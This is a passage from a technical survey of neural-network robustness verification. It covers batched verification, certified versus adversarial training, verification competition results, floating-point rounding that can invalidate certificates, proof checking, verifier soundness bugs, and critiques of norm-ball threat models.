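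BaVerLy bounds each ball separately up to a chosen hidden layer and combines them from there on, because merging the balls at the input would include too many images that belong to none of them. It gives each ball a binary variable and requires exactly one of these variables to be 1, so the values entering the next layer must lie within one ball's bounds.

In the small network, two inputs of class A at radius 0.25, (1, 0.5) and (1.4, 0.5), show why this is better than drawing one large box around all the limits.

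| Set of hidden values | h1 | h2 | Lower bound for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around (1, 0.5) | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| Ball around (1.4, 0.5) | 1.4 to 2.4 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.2 |
| One box around both | 1 to 2.4 | 0 to 1.4 | −0.2 |

The large box combines the lowest h1 from one ball with the highest h2 from the other. Keeping each ball's limits separate avoids this, and the verifier can certify both balls against C together.

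If the solver finds no failure, every ball in the batch is robust. If it finds one, the binary variables identify the ball it belongs to. The failure may not be real, because the limits at the hidden layer allow some values that no input produces. To keep the method complete, BaVerLy therefore checks that ball separately with MIPVerify, reusing the bounds it has already computed. It then sets the ball's binary variable to 0, and the solver continues with the rest of the batch from where it stopped.

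Batches work best when the network processes their inputs in similar ways. BaVerLy runs every input through the network, records which ReLUs are active and groups inputs whose records differ in few places. A ReLU that is active for one input and inactive for another is certain to be unstable in a batch containing both, and each unstable ReLU makes the search harder. BaVerLy also adjusts the batch size as it runs, based on how many balls it certifies per unit of time at each size.

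Across 20 test sets of 100 images each, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one with MIPVerify. The table shows the results for an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons at radius 0.03.

| Digit | Robust, out of correctly classified | MIPVerify | BaVerLy | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 of 98 | 13.87 h | 4.92 h | 2.8 |
| 1 | 96 of 100 | 23.63 h | 5.75 h | 4.1 |
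| 2 | 79 of 90 | 8.80 h | 5.70 h | 1.5 |
| 3 | 78 of 93 | 10.88 h | 6.23 h | 1.7 |

On this network, the speedup was larger for digits with few non-robust images. This fits the method, since each suspected failure requires a separate check. But a high share of robust images doesn't guarantee a large speedup. On a small convolutional network, the speedup for zeros was only a factor of 1.5, even though 95 of the 98 images were robust at radius 0.05.

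The balls had to be combined at the right place. A version that drew one box around them at the input proved at most two images robust in ten hours on that convolutional network, while BaVerLy settled all 98 in 1.36 hours. The baseline in these comparisons is a mixed-integer solver running on CPUs, so they don't show how much this kind of batching would add to a verifier like α,β-CROWN, which already bounds many subproblems in parallel on a GPU.

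## What have certificates shown about real networks?

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs in a test set that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies for a stated norm and radius. Wong and Kolter report the remainder, the share of inputs without a certificate, and call it the robust error.

### Between the certificate and the attack

Every certified image is robust, and no attack within the radius can succeed on a robust image. On any test set, therefore,

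certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The width of this range varied greatly in the early MNIST results at radius 0.1 in the infinity norm. Wong and Kolter's robustly trained network had an error of 4.11% under PGD and at most 5.82% according to the bounds, so its true robust accuracy was between 94.18% and 95.89%. For their ordinarily trained network, PGD reached an error of 81.68% and the bounds certified no inputs, so the true robust accuracy was between 0% and 18.32%.

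The radii at which certification still worked help explain that empty bound. Wong and Kolter searched for the largest certifiable radius around each test image. For correctly classified digits, it was typically about 0.007 on the ordinary network, far below the 0.1 they were testing, and about 0.1 on the robustly trained network.

The network for which Tjeng and colleagues later found an exact robust error of 4.38% probably had the same weights as Wong and Kolter's. They give Wong and Kolter's published file as their source, and both papers report 4.11% error under PGD. However, the error on unaltered digits is 1.80% in one paper and 1.89% in the other, a difference of nine images in 10,000. A later version of the file or a difference in handling the images could explain this. If the weights did differ, the earlier split of the 1.71% gap into attacks that PGD missed and robust images that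 the bounds failed to certify is only approximate.

Tjeng and colleagues also found exact errors for networks of the same architecture trained with Wong and Kolter's method for larger radii.

| Radius | Error on unaltered digits | Error under PGD | Exact robust error | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
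| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

Both estimates get worse as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.4, PGD missed adversarial examples for nearly 10% of the test images, while the bounds failed to certify about 13.5% that were robust.

PGD nearly always found an adversarial example when the closest one was near the original image, but its success rate fell sharply when the closest one was near the edge of the ball. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this by training a network to have its adversarial examples just inside the edge of the ball, so that it would look robust under PGD when it isn't.

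Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. Tjeng and colleagues ran the same method on the network for radius 0.1 with three mixed-integer solvers. It certified 95.62% of the images with the commercial solver Gurobi, but 95.18% and 92.70% with the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK. Certified accuracies are therefore comparable as measures of robustness only if the verifiers left few images undecided.

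The 94.18% figure comes from 10,000 test images, so it also has a sampling error of about half a percentage point either way as an estimate for new digits from the same source.

### Training on the bounds

Certified training, as Wong and Kolter do it, calculates the loss from the verifier's lower bounds on the margins instead of from the margins at the training image. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, accounting for how they affect the bounds, including the pre-activation bounds.

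Adversarial training is also meant to reduce the worst-case loss in the ball, but it uses the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which is at most the true worst case. Certified training uses an upper bound on the true worst case.

The small network shows why this makes a difference. Its second ReLU is unstable on the square of radius 0.5, because x1 − x2 runs from −0.5 to 1.5. Suppose training adds 0.5 to this ReLU's input and lowers the constants in the four logits to compensate (by 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B, 1 for C and 0.5 for D). The logits stay the same wherever x1 is at least x2, including at the centre and at the worst input, (0.5, 0). But the ReLU's input now runs from 0 to 2, so the ReLU is stable.

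| Training method | Margins used in the loss | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | At the centre | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, with a perfect attack | At the worst input | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Certified | Linear lower bounds | 1.14 | 1.02 |

Only certified training rewards this change. The linear bound for C rises from −0.05 to 0.2, which is C's exact minimum, so the square can now be certified without a split. The network is easier to verify, but no more robust at its worst input than before.

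The change also makes the network less flexible near the input. The line where its logits bend used to cross the square and now touches only one corner. A classifier needs such bends to separate its classes, but certified training pushes them out of the balls around the training images.

Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of unstable ReLUs in the network Wong and Kolter trained for radius 0.1 rose sharply once the radius exceeded 0.102. Two networks trained by other methods had no such abrupt rise.

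Changes made after training can also make a network easier to certify. Tjeng and colleagues took an MNIST network trained with semidefinite bounds, set the smallest 80% of its hidden-layer weights and the smallest 25% of its output weights to zero, and rescaled the rest. The share of images without a certificate fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, while the share for which the solver found adversarial examples rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%. Certified accuracy therefore rose because the solver timed out on fewer images, and there is no sign that the network became more robust.

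### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Wong and Kolter compared ordinary and certified training on four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, HAR (human activity classification) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives error rates for the infinity norm.

| Dataset and radius | Ordinary training: unaltered inputs | Ordinary training: bound | Certified training: unaltered inputs | Certified training: PGD | Certified training: bound |
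|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.07% | 100% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 9.36% | 100% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | 4.95% | 81.56% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 16.01% | 100% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(For SVHN, the paper's text gives slightly different figures, 34.52% under PGD and a bound of 42.09%.)

Certified training raised the error on unaltered inputs in every experiment, and more than doubled it on Fashion-MNIST. But it also brought the certified bound on error close to the error measured under attack, to within 0.4 percentage points on HAR. Training also took far longer. The MNIST network needed about five hours on one graphics card, which Wong and Kolter estimate is 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

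Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable for any robust classifier, since a network that has to give the same answer throughout a ball can't use small details that change within it. Certified training reduces accuracy further because its bounds include outputs that no input in the ball can produce, so it trains the network to resist impossible attacks as well as real ones.

### Certified or adversarial training?

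Adversarial training is more popular with practitioners than certified training, and a systematic comparison supports their choice on most tasks. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) trained networks with four certified methods and with adversarial training, then tested all the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The table shows how many percentage points higher the error was with certified training.

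| Dataset | Radius, infinity norm | Radius, 2-norm | Extra error on unaltered images | Extra error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.75 | up to 2 | 6 in the 2-norm, below zero in the infinity norm |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36/255 | up to 25 | up to 15 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 5/255 | up to 35 | up to 20 |

The robust-error comparisons use the best certified method, so a poor choice of method can't explain the gap. Certified training clearly did better only on MNIST in the infinity norm, the setting for much of the early work.

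To find out what widens the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used artificial data in which the two classes lie on concentric spheres. The gap grew with the attacker's radius and shrank with the distance between the classes. It also grew when the attacker had more directions to choose from, because one of them was then more likely to point towards the other class. With 500 training points in ten dimensions, this last effect reached 25 percentage points for unaltered inputs and 45 under attack.

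In that experiment the spheres were 20 apart and the attacker could move an input by only 5, so a perfectly robust classifier was possible. De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable neurons, which are ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive within the ball. When there are many of them, the relaxation is loose and the training loss is a poor estimate of the true worst case.

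Training with Wong and Kolter's tighter relaxation gave better results than training with interval bounds in the 2-norm, and in the infinity norm on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. This qualifies an earlier finding that loose interval bounds often work better for training than tighter ones. The relaxation didn't scale to TinyImageNet, so the comparison on that dataset doesn't include it.

This comparison is not final, for two reasons. AutoAttack, like any attack, gives only a lower limit on the true robust error, and it may miss more adversarial examples on adversarially trained networks because they have learned to resist attacks. But it would have to miss a great many to account for gaps of 15 or 20 points, which seems unlikely at these small radii. The more serious limitation is that all four certified methods train on bounds alone, whereas developers can also mix the two approaches by adding a small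 penalty from interval bounds to adversarial training.

However, a user may need a proof, and adversarially trained networks are harder to certify. Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST results at radius 0.1 can be used to compare two networks with the same architecture and a third, larger network.

| Training | ReLUs | Error on unaltered digits | Adversarial examples found | Images without a certificate |
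|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 4,804 | 0.96% | 4.21% | 7.21% |
| Certified | 4,804 | 1.89% | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| Certified | 48,064 | 1.19% | 2.73% | 2.74% |

The adversarially trained network made about half as many mistakes on unaltered digits as the certified network of the same size. Its true robust error could be anywhere from slightly lower than the certified network's to almost 3 percentage points higher, and even a complete verifier could not determine which network's was lower within its time limit. The larger certified network is provably more robust than either, but the table has no result for adversarial training at that size.

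On present evidence, certified training is worth its drawbacks when a proof is required, or when the task is as simple as MNIST in the infinity norm. De Bartolomeis and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training is the better choice if the goal is only to resist known attacks on photographs.

### CIFAR-10 and larger datasets

On harder images, accuracy on unaltered inputs soon becomes the main limit on certified accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues reported two early CIFAR-10 results in the infinity norm for networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds. At a radius of 2/255, the network classified 60.86% of unaltered images correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 49.80%. At 8/255, the figures were 27.07% and 22.40%.

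Networks trained for certification have since become much more accurate. Ladner and colleagues' 2026 timeout figures imply that their CIFAR-10 networks classify roughly 83% to 85% of unaltered images correctly at 2/255 and 58% at 8/255. The figure for one of their TinyImageNet networks, at 1/255, is 41.21%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed these figures, and it is lower if adversarial examples exist or the verifier runs out of time.

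If every image that did not time out got a definite answer, certified accuracy is below the true robust accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 networks for 8/255 and at most 2.4 to 4.0 points on the TinyImageNet networks. A better verifier could therefore add little in these cases, and higher certified accuracy has to come mainly from better networks. On the wide CIFAR-10 network for 2/255, the gap could be as large as 14.3 points, so a better verifier could still help.

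The figures are far lower with 1,000 classes. For example, Xu and colleagues' network reached 8.73% on downscaled ImageNet at 1/255. De Bartolomeis and colleagues left ImageNet out of their comparison because they judged that certified training with convex relaxations doesn't scale to it.

### The verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers each year at VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives full results for the 2025 edition, in which seven tools competed on 16 benchmarks in the regular track. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum total score is 1,600.

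| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on a design that combines linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. Under a second scoring rule, which allowed counterexamples a tolerance of one millionth, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600 points.

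SobolBox samples inputs and refines the most extreme outputs it finds, so its "proofs" are only confident guesses, as its developer acknowledges. It reported more proofs than PyRAT, but a large share of them failed a slightly different test. Under the second rule, its wrong or unsupported answers rose from 55 to 437.

The competition doesn't measure certified accuracy. Many of its queries are about other properties, such as whether an aircraft controller gives safe advice or a database index stays within its error limits. The image benchmarks also leave out many easy cases, such as the CIFAR-100 images that plain CROWN can verify. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, selected 100 images per network, around 18% of them with known adversarial examples. Teams can also tune their tools to each benchmark before the final test, so a user with a new network may see a different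 ranking. The organisers list reducing this tuning as an idea for future editions.

### Large networks and transformers

The size of a network in the competition is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,000 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | none (one numerical output) |
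| Residual network on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 10 |

The lattice networks have mostly zero weights and only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input range directly. VGG-16 has far more inputs, but some queries let the attacker change only some of them. Its inclusion in the benchmark list therefore doesn't mean that any tool can certify VGG-16 against changes to the whole image.

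Verification of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, is at a much earlier stage. Their attention layers multiply together values computed from the input and apply softmax inside the network, so a verifier has to bound many more kinds of operation than in a ReLU network. The α,β-CROWN team designed the competition's vision transformers to be easy to verify for transformers, with two or three layers and three attention heads. They also replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is affine after training.

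The two transformers classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The team trained both mainly on adversarial examples, adding a small interval-bound penalty for the second. The queries use an infinity-norm radius of 1/255 and cover 100 images per network, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The team first removed images that a strong attack could break and images that a method like CROWN could easily verify, leaving only those that neither could easily settle. Judging by the verifier teams' own descriptions, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered this benchmark.

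Other benchmarks contain transformers in easier settings. One has image generators of up to 68 million parameters, some with vision transformers, but only five inputs can vary. Another, safeNLP, uses sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, but the verifier checks only a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs, so the proof doesn't cover the language model. The certificate covers a box of numbers around some rewordings of a sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it.

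### Randomised smoothing

De Bartolomeis and colleagues list randomised smoothing as the other main kind of certified defence. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class the network predicts most often. The guarantee applies only to this smoothed classifier, so the network's own prediction may still change within the ball.

If the network predicts the top class with probability at least p > 1/2 under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed prediction can't change within a 2-norm radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. Since p has to be estimated from random samples, the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it can handle networks far too large for bound propagation, but it has to run them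 many times for each input.

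## When can a computed positive minimum fail to protect?

The proof that a positive minimum margin rules out adversarial examples assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, and it covers only inputs inside the ball. Actual networks and verifiers use rounded arithmetic, and verifiers can have bugs. The network in use may also differ from the verified one, and an attacker may use inputs outside the ball.

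### Rounding in the network

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of each operation. At radius 0.599, just below the exact limit of 0.6, the small network's lowest margin over C is 0.002. Its margins over B and D are higher, so the network is robust at this radius. The table shows what happens at (0.449, −0.099), a point in the ball, when the network runs on a machine that keeps only three significant digits.

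| Quantity | Exact value | With three digits |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| h2 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| A's logit, h1 + h2 | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| 2·h2 | 1.096 | 1.10 |
| C's logit, 2·h2 − 0.2 | 0.896 | 0.900 |
| Margin over C | 0.002 | −0.002 |

Rounding 1.096 to 1.10 adds 0.004, which is more than the margin, so the machine predicts C.

Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps about seven digits. Its rounding errors are small, but they can build up over millions of operations and depend on the order of those operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which comes to 0 in single precision because the format can't represent 2^24 + 1. Subtracting before adding gives 1. The order can change with the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together, so the same network can produce slightly different logits on different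 machines.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to refute results from MIPVerify. They took 64 MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that MIPVerify had certified and dimmed each one until it could only just be certified. They then searched the ball around each dimmed image for misclassified inputs, using five standard convolution implementations. The search succeeded for 82 of the 320 image-implementation pairs. Of these, 32 used the fast Winograd method, which has larger rounding errors.

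Loose bounds leave some room for rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the room loose bounds leave isn't always enough. He tested a certifier that does its own calculations exactly and uses a loose limit on how fast each margin can change. He found false certificates on single-precision networks, but only at 2-norm radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, his search around ordinary test images found none.

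For ordinary networks in single precision, rounding seems to matter mainly when the margin is very close to zero. Half precision is riskier, with false certificates at radii of up to about 0.009. A malicious designer can also build a network whose rounding errors invalidate certificates at ordinary radii.

### Solver tolerances

Mixed-integer solvers also round, and they deliberately accept solutions that violate a constraint very slightly or in which a binary variable is only close to 0 or 1. These tolerances enlarge the set of allowed solutions, so when they cause an error, it is usually a false adversarial example, which a user can detect by running the network on it.

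A solver may also stop once its best solution is within a permitted gap of its lower bound. If the gap is 0.01, the solver could stop with a best margin of 0.004 and a lower bound of −0.006. A verifier that took 0.004 as the minimum would then certify a ball that may contain an adversarial example. The verifier should use the lower bound instead, although rounding can affect that number too.

### Allowing for rounding errors

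A simple precaution is to require the margin to exceed a small threshold instead of zero. A threshold of 0.01 would have prevented the false certificate in the three-digit example. But a threshold gives a guarantee only if it is larger than the combined rounding errors of the network and the verifier everywhere in the ball. No fixed threshold works for every network, because scaling up the last layer enlarges the rounding errors along with the margins. Jia and Rinard also warn against verifying a radius of 0.1 and then claiming 0.09999, since the error in an unsound verifier's radius may be larger than the 0.00001 difference.

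Murray instead calculates the most that rounding could change the margin at any point in the ball, and requires the margin to exceed this amount as well. An optional second step runs the network in double precision to measure some of the errors, so that the required margin can be smaller. The table shows the share of test inputs certified in the 2-norm, whether or not the prediction is correct. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements.

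| Dataset | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

CIFAR-10 lost the most because its input vectors are very long compared with the radius. A network with the same architecture trained on handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points.

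Outward rounding also allows for these errors. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact result. In the three-digit example, outward rounding would put C's logit between 0.89 and 0.90. The lower bound on the margin would then be −0.002, and the verifier wouldn't certify the ball.

The claim that DeepZ and a related verifier, DeepPoly, are sound under floating-point arithmetic rests on outward rounding. Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding gives an interval that contains the exact result but not necessarily the result the network computes. For example, a verifier that calculates 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gets an interval containing only 1, while a network that adds the 1 before subtracting outputs 0. To contain the network's result, the verifier has to use the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the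 network.

Outward rounding can also make the bounds too loose to be useful. Murray tested GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. Accounting for single-precision rounding in the network reduced its certified accuracy from 41.26% to 0.02% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.09% to 90.46% on MNIST.

According to Murray, most other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. Their certificates are strong evidence when the margin is well above zero, but they aren't strict proofs about the running program.

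Verifying the program itself is still difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives results for eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. In their basic configurations, CBMC solved 371 tasks correctly but wrongly reported a violation in 121 others, while ESBMC made no errors but solved only 162. PeSCo wrongly accepted ten properties as true.

Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which restrict weights and activations to a limited set of values. If these values are suitably spaced, rounding each result to the nearest one removes the numerical errors, so the verifier's results can match the network's exactly.

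### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record a proof that a separate program can check. Marabou writes this proof as a tree in which each branch fixes the phase of a ReLU and each leaf shows that the remaining constraints contradict each other. For C in the small network at radius 0.5, the proof would start by assuming that the margin is zero or less somewhere in the square.

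- If the second ReLU is active, then 2·x2 + 0.2 ≤ 0. Since x2 ≥ 0, this would mean 0.2 ≤ 0.
- If it is inactive, then x1 + x2 + 0.2 ≤ 0. Since x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0, this would mean 0.7 ≤ 0.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the sums are right. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that a checker is simple enough to be formally verified, while a full verifier usually isn't. If a rounding error has caused a mistake in Marabou's result, the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning, according to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

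The proof checker can also have faults. Marabou's original checker was written in C++, which raised doubts about its floating-point calculations. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore rebuilt it in Imandra, a language and theorem prover that let them prove properties of the checker (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024).

The main practical problem with proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removed unnecessary steps, which made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for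 the verification competition. But even a proof checked in exact arithmetic doesn't cover rounding in the network unless the proof models it.

### Bugs and disagreements

Bugs in a verifier are hard to find when the correct answers to its queries are unknown. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported verifying every query in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

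Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *SoundnessBench* and offer a way to find such errors. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs but resist strong attacks everywhere else in the ball. This produced 206 hidden adversarial examples, so any certificate for a ball containing one is false.

The tests exposed bugs in three verifiers. When it split on activations, α,β-CROWN falsely certified all ten balls on two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small blocks of values. NeuralSAT did the same. Both used a library that treated the blocks as never overlapping or leaving gaps, and its developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely certified 29 of 30 balls on three other networks, and the cause is still unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false results on the networks they supported.

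Competitions also reveal errors when tools disagree. The 2021 rules didn't require a counterexample. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that the main scoring method treated an answer as wrong only if one tool disagreed with all the others, and acknowledges that the lone tool might have been right. A concrete counterexample usually settles the question because, as *DelBugV* (2023) explains, running the network on it shows which verifier is wrong.

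This test is less clear when the judges allow a tolerance. At radius 0.59995, the small network is robust, with a lowest margin of 0.0001. If the judges let inputs exceed the radius by 0.0001, a tool could submit a point where C beats A, and both "robust" and "not robust" would count as correct. Ladner and colleagues therefore required every counterexample in 2026 to lie exactly within the stated input set. They still allowed an error of 0.0001 in the outputs, but a counterexample that needed this allowance couldn't count against another tool's proof.

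The 2026 competition results list 955 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for Agate (an early prototype), 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These totals include claimed violations without a valid counterexample, so they are not counts of false certificates. Formatting can also inflate such totals. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that NeuralSAT and CORA lost points for correct answers in an unexpected format.

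### A different network or a different radius

A correct certificate may not apply to the system that people use. Developers often quantise a network after training to make it run faster, which changes its weights. Suppose they round the small network's weights and constants to the nearest multiple of 0.5. The constant in C's logit changes from −0.2 to 0, and A and C tie along the whole bottom edge of the square of radius 0.5, where the original network had a margin of at least 0.2. The quantised network therefore needs its own certificate.

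Preprocessing can change the size of an attack before it reaches the network. If a program shrinks a photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels, changes of up to ε remain at most ε. A sharpening filter that triples each pixel and subtracts two neighbours can turn changes of ε into changes of 5ε. A certificate for the network alone at radius ε would then not cover every attack of size ε on the original photograph.

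Normalisation can lead to an error in the units of ε. Many image classifiers subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation σ, so a change of ε becomes ε/σ. If σ is 0.25, a change of 8/255 (about 0.031) becomes about 0.125, and a verifier that works on normalised inputs must use that value. If someone enters 0.031 by mistake, the certificate covers changes of only 2/255 in the original image.

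How much change a radius allows depends on the norm as well as the units. Murray divided his 2-norm radius by the square root of the number of inputs to compare his results with GPUPoly's infinity-norm ones. For MNIST, this turned a radius of 0.3 into about 0.0107 per pixel, far less than the infinity-norm radius of 0.3 used in other MNIST tests.

### What the certificate leaves out

Even with exact arithmetic and the right network, a certificate covers only the inputs in its ball. Moving a white line one pixel to the side can change some pixels from 0 to 1, a change ten times the common MNIST radius of 0.1. Rotations and stickers can also change pixels by large amounts. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites work showing that a change in lighting can look realistic even when it alters pixel values a lot.

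A certificate for the predicted label also doesn't show that the label is right. On HIGGS, Murray's real-arithmetic baseline certified 82.88% of the test inputs, but only 62.69% were both certified and correctly classified, so about a quarter of the certified predictions were wrong.

### Are norm balls a good model of attackers?

Critics argue that norm balls bear little relation to what real attackers do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks researchers to describe a realistic attacker or give another reason for studying small changes. It also notes that solutions for norm balls haven't worked in other settings. For example, an attacker who controls the camera can choose a new viewpoint, as *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) discusses.

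*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) accepts norm balls for basic research but warns that "the norm ball is not the real game". It describes a network that resisted changes bounded in the infinity norm but failed against changes bounded in the 1-norm, and notes that a certificate likewise covers only one ball.

Carlini and colleagues agreed in 2019 that norm balls are a very limited model, but defended them because they give researchers a well-defined problem on which to make progress. They argued that a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, which would make robustness in a norm ball a minimum requirement.

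This is a good reason to test small changes, but not a proof. An attacker who can only move a camera may be unable to produce the pixel changes that fool the network. Robustness across the ball is a strict minimum requirement only if the attacker can produce every input in it.

A verifier can minimise the same margins over sets of inputs other than norm balls. Suppose an attacker of the small network can only change the brightness, multiplying both inputs by the same factor s between 0.2 and 2. The inputs are (s, 0.5·s), and both ReLUs stay active. The margins are 1.25·s for B, s + 0.2 for C and 1.5·s + 1.2 for D. They are smallest at s = 0.2, where they equal 0.25, 0.4 and 1.5. All three minima are positive, so the network is certified against all these brightness changes, even though the brightest input, (2, 1), is well outside the largest infinity-norm ball that can be certified.

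Realistic sets are harder to describe. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include, covers tiny camera movements in indoor scenes, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Its designers use a detailed 3D model of each scene to calculate the range of values each pixel can take as the camera moves, and the verifier checks the resulting box.
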